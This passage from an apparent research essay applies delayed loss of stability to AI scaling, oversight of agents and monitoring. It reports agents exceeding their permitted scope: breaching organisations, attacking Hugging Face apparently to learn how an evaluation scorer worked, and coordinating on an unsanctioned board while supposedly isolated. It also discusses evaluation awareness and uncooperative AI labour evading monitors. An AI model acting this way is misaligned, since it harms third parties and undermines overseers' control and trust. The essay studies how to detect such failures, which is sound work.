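of all steps. For a final learning rate 5% above the threshold this is 9% of the run, and for one 25% above it is 35%. In their language models of 60 to 350 million weights, higher final learning rates did need longer warmup to avoid failure. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also links short warmup and high learning rates to early loss spikes. But Topollai and Choromanska measured loss and failures, not deviations along the sharpest direction, and their formula lets contraction accumulate without a noise floor. Batch noise would probably erase much of that stored contraction.

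Sometimes the ramp comes from training itself. Engineers have reported loss spikes in large models after long calm stretches. In *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved that a spike can follow a calm stretch in a very simple model. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, can gradually raise the effective learning rate while the loss is still falling. Their upper bound on the wait before the instability starts grows logarithmically with how closely the weights had aligned with the best direction. The instability then ends because it lowers the effective learning rate again. They present this as one stylized mechanism, not as an explanation of the spikes in large models.

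A visible change can also come long after a fast crossing of the stability threshold. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a run on a small arithmetic task in which a symmetric internal state became unstable within about 40 steps, but the visible change came thousands of steps later. The change had to grow from noise, and its growth rate just past the threshold was tiny, so this delay doesn't require contraction built up before the crossing. The bifurcation is also a pitchfork in the network's representation, whereas Itin's flip bifurcation occurs in the optimizer's dynamics.

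No published study appears to have measured a delay of Itin's kind in large-scale small-batch training, or ruled one out. The practical obstacle is the measurement. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid computing the sharpness directly, which is too costly for large models. They search for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and this takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. With this method they found curvature rising throughout the training of a language model with 7 billion weights. They also extended the stability limit to Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. For the rescaled sharpness, the limit is

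(2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β)

where β is the momentum coefficient and γ the strength of weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero.

Their measure averages the curvatures along the step, weighted by how much of the gradient lies in each direction. During a delay, almost none of the gradient lies in the sharpest direction, because the deviation there is still tiny. In small full-batch tests, the measure stayed nearly flat while the true sharpness climbed, and then the measure jumped to the threshold. With smaller batches it rose gradually from the start, perhaps because noise kept the sharpest direction active. This low-compute measure is therefore least reliable when there is little noise, which is also the condition that favours a long delay.

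## Whether fast capability scaling could hide an instability in AI systems

Itin's network stayed near its minimum for tens of steps after that minimum had become unstable, because the deviation needed time to grow back. A similar delay might occur in AI development as a whole. Capability is rising quickly, and developers judge each new system largely by how it behaves in tests. If AI systems have already crossed a stability threshold, good test results could mean only that the instability has not had time to show.

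Let c be the capability of an AI system, or the computing power behind it, and let y measure how far the system's behaviour departs from what its developers accept. In a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, y could be the share of tasks in which agents evade their instructions. At a fixed c, a small y grows at a rate a(c), or shrinks if a(c) is negative. The hypothesis is that c has passed the threshold where a(c) turns positive, and that y is still too small to notice only because it shrank so much while c was below the threshold. Unlike most other worries about AI safety, this hypothesis implies that if developers stopped raising capability today and kept the system running, its behaviour would get worse by itself.

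The mechanism works only under certain conditions:

- The system carries one state through the ramp, so that the deviation left over at one level of capability is the same one that grows at the next.
- Acceptable behaviour attracted the system strongly before the threshold, which made the deviation very small.
- Disturbances stay weak. Otherwise they set a floor for the deviation and erase the stored contraction.
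- Acceptable behaviour is still a steady state after the threshold, although it now repels. If it disappears, as at a fold, the system leaves soon afterwards.
- A small push dies out before the threshold and grows after it.

Steady pressure, such as a training reward that slightly favours cheating, can also end a delay early, unless oscillation averages out its effect, as at a Hopf bifurcation. A long delay in an AI system is therefore plausible only if the deviation oscillates or if hardly any steady pressure acts on it.

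No published study appears to apply delayed loss of stability to capability scaling. The closest work models feedback between AI and its own development, or between AI agents and the people who oversee them, and most of it holds parameters fixed.

### The speed of the ramp

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for this horizon since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The 89-day rate amounts to about 17-fold growth per year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, or roughly sevenfold growth per year, for the horizon at 80% success.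 The current rate is uncertain because the best models have reached horizons above 16 hours, which METR considers unreliable with its present tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 data insight on the same index gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so by this measure the pace has been steady since the speed-up.

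These figures describe the ramp but not the delay. Calculating the delay also requires knowing where the threshold lies and how quickly deviations shrink before it and grow after it, and nobody has measured any of these for an AI system's behaviour. Whether the ramp counts as slow depends on the system. A doubling time of three or four months is extremely long compared with a training step, but similar to the interval between major model releases and perhaps to the time an institution takes to notice a problem and respond.

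### A single training run

The weights carry a single state throughout a training run, so training best meets the condition of continuity. But the delay Itin measured concerns the optimiser's threshold, where the weights start to flip across a valley of the loss. That threshold has no known connection to whether the trained model behaves acceptably.

The hypothesis applies only if unacceptable behaviour corresponds to some direction in the space of weights, and training pulls the weights back along that direction early in the run and pushes them out along it later. The usual order of training makes this unlikely, because developers apply much of their safety training after pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from text. The strongest contraction therefore comes after a large part of the ramp.

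Training on random batches also adds noise at every step. Itin points out that, at a fixed noise level, oscillations may reach a visible amplitude at or before the threshold if the sweep is slow enough. Any delay in an ordinary training run would therefore require a fast sweep, weak noise, or both.

### A series of released models

A released model usually has fixed weights, so although its answers vary at random, their distribution stays the same over time. It resembles a frozen system at one value of capability, and nothing in it can grow between conversations. If its successor starts from random weights, the successor's own training determines how far its behaviour departs from what is acceptable.

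Researchers can look for a threshold by comparing models of different capability, without waiting for a sudden change in behavior. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues did this for preference instability in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024). They consider it a risk factor for a model that would disable its own alignment if it could, and they found more of it in larger and more capable models of that time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly proposes comparing how much effort it takes to bring increasingly capable models to a fixed safety target. In that framework, failures that no test detects create a gap between observed and true alignment, which can make failures that already exist look delayed.

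Some state passes from one model to the next, because developers train new models on the outputs of older ones (distillation), text written by earlier models ends up in new training data, and successive models share much of their training pipeline. The growth of an unwanted behaviour then depends on m, the ratio of its frequency in one generation to its frequency in the previous one. Suppose the behaviour affects 0.1% of tasks when m is 1, and m then rises by 0.1 with each generation. The share passes 5% in the tenth generation, when m is 2. If m rises by 0.5 per generation instead, it does so in the fifth, when m is 3.5. As in other noise-limited ramps, the faster increase takes m further past the threshold of 1, but in less time.

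EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, models this inheritance in its post *dynamical models of ai governability*. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool, and each reproduces itself in the next generation. The cooperative pool also accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitoring catches and repairs part of the uncooperative labour. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5%, passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do, and settles near 25%.

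This rise is not a delayed instability. In the model, at the central values for detection and repair, a small uncooperative share grows by itself only if uncooperative labour reproduces about 1.4 times as effectively as cooperative labour. EleutherAI's central estimate is that the two reproduce equally well, so the share rises only because leakage keeps adding to it. This steady push in one direction would prevent a long delay even if a threshold existed.

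EleutherAI's model also suggests that faster scaling need not hide more instability. It measures time by the growth of AI labour and assumes that models are replaced and monitoring improves in step with that growth, so a faster takeoff follows the same path in less time without overshooting further. The result depends on that assumption, and EleutherAI lists as a limitation that models might instead be replaced at a human pace. If people need a fixed number of months to find and repair a fault, faster scaling lets capability rise further before they finish.

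### Systems that keep learning or remembering

An AI system that developers update continually, without retraining it from scratch, would come closest to the standard slow-passage model. One set of weights would pass through every level of capability, and regular corrections would provide the contraction. But the updates and the changing mix of users and tasks would disturb the weights. Without a measured noise level, nobody can say how much of the accumulated contraction would survive.

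A model with fixed weights can still carry state, because an agent can keep notes between tasks and every conversation has a history. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, studied how a conversation's history can lead to harmful output. They represent the conversation so far, a typical acceptable output and a typical harmful output as vectors inside the model. Whichever output matches the history better comes next. Each acceptable output joins the history and can shift the balance towards the harmful one, so the model can switch to harmful output after a predictable number of acceptable replies.

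They tested their formula on six models with 124 to 410 million weights. The formula agreed with the content of the full sentences in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting an immediate tip would have been right in 13 of the 18, so the formula's advantage comes from three cases. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the theory to many layers. Its rule correctly distinguished immediate from later tipping in 19 of 21 cases, with models of up to 12 billion weights.

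In this theory, the growing conversation history acts as a kind of ramp, and the output changes as soon as the balance between the two vectors changes sign. A long run of good replies before a tip therefore looks like a delay but is not one, because the system has not yet crossed the threshold. The hypothesis about scaling requires a system that has already crossed it. Neither paper varies capability during a conversation.

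### Agents and their overseers

A population of agents under supervision can have a Hopf bifurcation. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that gain from misbehaving and an institution that punishes them on the basis of old information. If x is the share of agents that misbehave, his equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[G − K p(x(t − Δ))]

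Here G is the gain from misbehaving, K is the cost of punishment, and p is the probability of punishment, which rises with the share that the institution saw a time Δ earlier. At the steady state x*, the expected punishment equals the gain. Without a lag, a small deviation from x* shrinks at the rate b = K x*(1 − x*) p′(x*). With a lag, the correction always arrives late, and the steady state loses stability when

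bΔ = π/2

Beyond this value, misbehaviour and punishment chase each other in cycles about four times as long as the lag.

Scaling could push such a system across its threshold if more capable agents adapt faster while their overseers do not. For illustration, suppose the lag is one month, and the agents' speed of adaptation, and with it b, doubles every four months. If chance initially moves the share by 3 percentage points, which is typical of 240 agents choosing independently between two equally likely actions, a linear estimate gives a swing of 30 points about six months after the crossing, when b is almost three times its critical value. If b instead doubles every two years, the swing reaches 30 points after about 15 months, when b is about 1.5 times its critical value. The estimate is crude for the faster ramp because b changes a lot within one cycle.

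In this example, the delay comes entirely from growth after the threshold, because chance variation keeps the deviation from becoming very small. More agents would reduce this variation if they acted independently, but copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them may barely reduce it.

Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, with a different fixed lag in each run. Agents that reacted immediately to a low risk of punishment were stable without a lag, but 96% of their runs ended in large swings once the lag reached 8 steps. Agents with a fixed policy never developed these swings. Agents that learned from past punishment developed them in 66% of runs at a lag of 20 steps, although only about 42% of their runs were stable without a lag. The agents are simple learning programs, not language models. Itkin also did not ramp the lag, so his results support the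 existence of the threshold but do not measure a delay in crossing it.

### AI tipping-point models and the missing ramp

The model closest to the hypothesis is in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which describes AI that speeds up the research behind its successors. The model's reproduction number is the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, a small gain in capability amplifies itself over successive development cycles, and below 1 its effect fades. The feedback strength and the rate both change as capability grows, so the system's own growth moves the reproduction number through 1.

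Burtsev emphasises that a system can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible. In his scenario with moderate feedback, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, stays above 1 for about five years and peaks near 1.06, but according to his equations the yearly gain in capability rises by no more than about 2% in that time. In a scenario with weaker feedback, the system never crosses the threshold, yet it reaches his marker for human-level AI 2.7 years earlier than without feedback. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a crossing. Burtsev chose the constants for illustration, not as a forecast.

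The threshold stays hidden in this model because growth just above it is slow. Before the crossing, a small gain in capability shrinks by only a few per cent, whereas a small disturbance in the standard model, ramped from −0.5 at ε = 0.01, shrinks by a factor of about 270,000. In this model, growth after the crossing therefore has almost no earlier shrinkage to cancel, so there is almost no memory effect. The model also has no noise, and it doesn't oscillate because a real eigenvalue passes through zero at the threshold.

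Improvements take time to feed back into better research, and this lag limits growth after the threshold. With Burtsev's lag of half a year and a reproduction number of 1.06, growth cannot exceed about 12% a year, however fast research runs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that, in another model of self-improving AI, any fixed lag rules out infinite growth in a finite time. Neither result concerns the delayed loss of stability that can occur when a parameter is ramped through a threshold.

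Other models of AI tipping points leave out the gradual change in the control parameter. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) treats a control parameter, such as computing power, as a random number near a fold-type threshold. He argues that the probability of extreme losses then follows from the probability that the parameter exceeds the threshold. His loss is zero below the threshold and takes its new value as soon as the parameter exceeds it, so the model rules out any delay. The argument is also inconsistent, because it assumes that the new state is infinitely far away just past the threshold, but in the fold it uses as an example, that distance starts from zero.

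Two models concern people who rely on AI. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge normally support each other, but if AI makes one undermine the other, they start to oscillate at a Hopf bifurcation. One illustrated cycle takes 31.5 years. The bifurcation diagram shows the outcome at successive fixed values of a parameter, not while the parameter is changing. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a state of high human ability disappears at a critical intensity of AI use. This is a fold bifurcation, so if AI use increased slowly, the loss of ability would lag only a little behind the critical point.

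*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between an attacker's capability and a defender's prevention. A boundary separates starting states that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway growth. The model holds both sides' efforts constant, so it cannot show what happens when one side accelerates.

### The agent incidents of 2026

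Several AI agents exceeded their permitted scope in 2026, and in some cases the public learned of it much later. This gap could be mistaken for a delayed instability.

On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack, and the detailed reports came out about six weeks after the attack.

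The gap at Anthropic was longer. The company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Both gaps are cases of late detection, in which the agents had already acted and people took time to find out, investigate or publish. During a delayed loss of stability, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour is still too small to see, so better monitoring of the output would find almost nothing.

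Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use, does not explain these cases either, because the agents misbehaved during evaluations. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack seemed intended mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A rare trigger is harder to rule out. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about nine times out of ten, while a million tasks in real use will produce about 100 cases. The misbehaviour then appears after a long quiet period, even though its probability never changed. More use reveals it whether or not capability rises.

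In the Hugging Face attack, a behaviour spread through an interacting group, which is one feature the hypothesis would lead people to look for. If participation grew at a steady rate from a few agents, researchers could measure that rate from the logs. But the attack lasted three days, far too short a time for capability to rise appreciably, so growth in participation would show that the group was unstable at a fixed capability. To show a delay, researchers would also need evidence that an earlier, less capable group had already been unstable without anyone noticing.

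Tests of separate models can reveal a trend without any delay because nothing is ramped. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports on a test for which the UK AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

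### Observations that would discriminate

The most informative experiment holds capability fixed and keeps the whole system running, including the agents' memories, their messages to each other and their overseers. Testing a single model with fixed weights and no memory would reveal nothing, because nothing in it can grow. The experiment also has to run long enough for slow growth to become visible. If misconduct in a group of agents starts at 0.1% of tasks and grows by 10% a day, it reaches only about 0.2% after a week and takes about six weeks to pass 5%, so evaluators who stopped after a week would judge the group safe.

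A deliberate push makes an instability show sooner, as it does in physical systems. In a sealed environment, researchers could give a few agents a mild form of an unwanted habit, such as skipping a required check, and measure whether it spreads or dies out. For a model that keeps learning, they could train the habit in slightly, resume normal training and see whether it fades. They would need to try several kinds of push, because a single one may miss the unstable direction. Repeating the test at increasing levels of capability would show the habit fading more slowly and then growing. The isolation could fail, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack were also supposed to be isolated.

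Running newer tests on older models helps identify problems that were detected late. EleutherAI recommends these retrospective audits. It predicted that a newer audit would find more misbehaviour in the same model, and it reports that Anthropic's published model documentation supports this prediction. Such a result suggests that the earlier tests missed misbehaviour that was already present.

| Explanation for good test results | Long run at fixed capability | Small push | Newer tests on an older model |
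|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed loss of stability | misbehaviour grows from a tiny start | grows | find little unless they run for long |
| Late detection | misbehaviour continues at a steady rate | need not grow | find what earlier tests missed |
| Evaluation awareness | behaviour differs between tests and real use | need not grow | find more if they are more realistic |
| Rare trigger | occasional failures at a steady rate | dies out unless it contains the trigger | find more if they include more runs |

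Researchers could also test whether the history of the ramp affects when a system fails. They could bring two copies of a continually trained system to the same capability, one quickly and one after a long period at a lower level, and then continue both ramps at the same speed. If the copy with the longer period failed later, the contraction it built up during that period would have survived the noise. If both failed at about the same capability, noise or steady pressure would determine the point of failure.

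Passive monitoring is a weaker substitute for these experiments. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) calls for early-warning indicators modelled on critical slowing down, but during a ramp such indicators do not show when the system crosses the stability threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. When loss of stability is delayed, the first discontinuity in behaviour is the jump itself, so an alarm on it comes too late. Their proposal to reassess plans at agreed levels of capability, for example once AI automates more than half of AI research, suits this case better because capability can be measured while the deviation is still invisible. A developer could schedule a long run and a set of small pushes at each agreed level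 before scaling further.
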